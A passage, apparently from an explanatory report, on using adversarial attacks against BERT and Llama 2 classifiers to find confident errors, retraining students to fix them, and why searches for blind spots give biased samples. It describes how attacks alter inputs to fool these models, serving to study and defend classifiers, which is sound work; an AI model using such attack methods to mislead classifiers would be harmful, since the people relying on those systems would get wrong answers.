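| Does the text answer the question, BERT | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| Does the text answer the question, Llama 2 | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |

The paper reports that confident errors fell by an average of 19.08 per cent across both attacks and both kinds of writer, although its published counts give an average closer to 23 per cent. By the same counts, relabelling reduced confident errors by only about 8 per cent. GPT-3.5 cost $46 and the human participants cost $1,072.

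These errors occurred under attack, and ordinary users would not meet them. BERT got about 645 of the 12,500 unaltered film reviews wrong, but made 1,882 confident errors once the attack had altered them. Retraining changed accuracy on the unaltered texts by no more than about one percentage point in either direction. In this study, retraining made it harder for an attack to cause confident errors in the students, which may or may not help with a gift-card question that nobody has tampered with.

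We also can't tell from the totals whether retraining created new blind spots. A fall from 952 to 851 could mean that 101 errors disappeared, or that 300 disappeared and 199 new ones appeared. In the one case where the total rose, from 1,923 to 2,028, at least 105 test texts must have become confident errors. Lippmann and colleagues found that several participants hadn't understood that task, so poor examples probably caused the rise.

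A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that retraining made the network less confident in its mistakes but did little to reduce their number. The researchers removed every film review containing any of 600 negative words from a small network's training data. They then described this gap themselves and had ChatGPT write examples to fill it. After retraining, confident errors under attack fell from 4,394 to 845. But the attack succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent before retraining, and accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by less than a percentage point.

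That would be a modest gain for a classifier working alone. But in an escalation loop, lower confidence could be enough to end a blind spot, as it was in Tomanek and colleagues' experiment. The drawback is that the student may also become less confident in correct answers and send them to the teacher unnecessarily. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

### What a search can miss

A search can find only the errors that its designers, workers or models allow it to find. The bandit relies on its groups, and Han and colleagues point out that it may never query errors scattered thinly across many groups. Most of these methods also look at only one critical class. If the shop searched only for wrongly promised refunds, it would miss refunds that the student wrongly refused.

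People and language models miss different things. In Lippmann and colleagues' study, one participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 had missed. Searching with a language model is riskier when that model is also the teacher. Kim and colleagues found that models often share the same wrong answers. A teacher that also treats gift cards as refundable wouldn't suggest them as a weakness, and it would mislabel any example it wrote about them.

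The errors that a search finds are also a biased sample. Hateful entries make up 54 per cent of the data in *Learning from the Worst*, whereas Attenberg and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 web pages are hateful. The dataset's mix may be useful for training, but it doesn't show how much hate speech a classifier misses. Bennette and colleagues similarly warn that if their ratio is above 1, this suggests that the classifier is overconfident but doesn't prove it, because the search chose the inputs.

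Importance weights can't correct this for a search by adversarial distance, because the search always picks the inputs with the lowest distances and the others have no chance of being selected. The bandit draws at random within each group, so the shop could multiply each group's error rate by the group's size and add up the results. Even then, if a group's first few queries find no errors by chance, the group gets fewer queries later and its estimate tends to stay too low.

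A drop in the number of errors found is equally hard to interpret. If the workers expose 40 false promises this month and 10 next month, the student may have improved, or the workers may have run out of ideas. To estimate how many confident errors remain, the shop would still need to run random checks and keep their results separate from those of the search.
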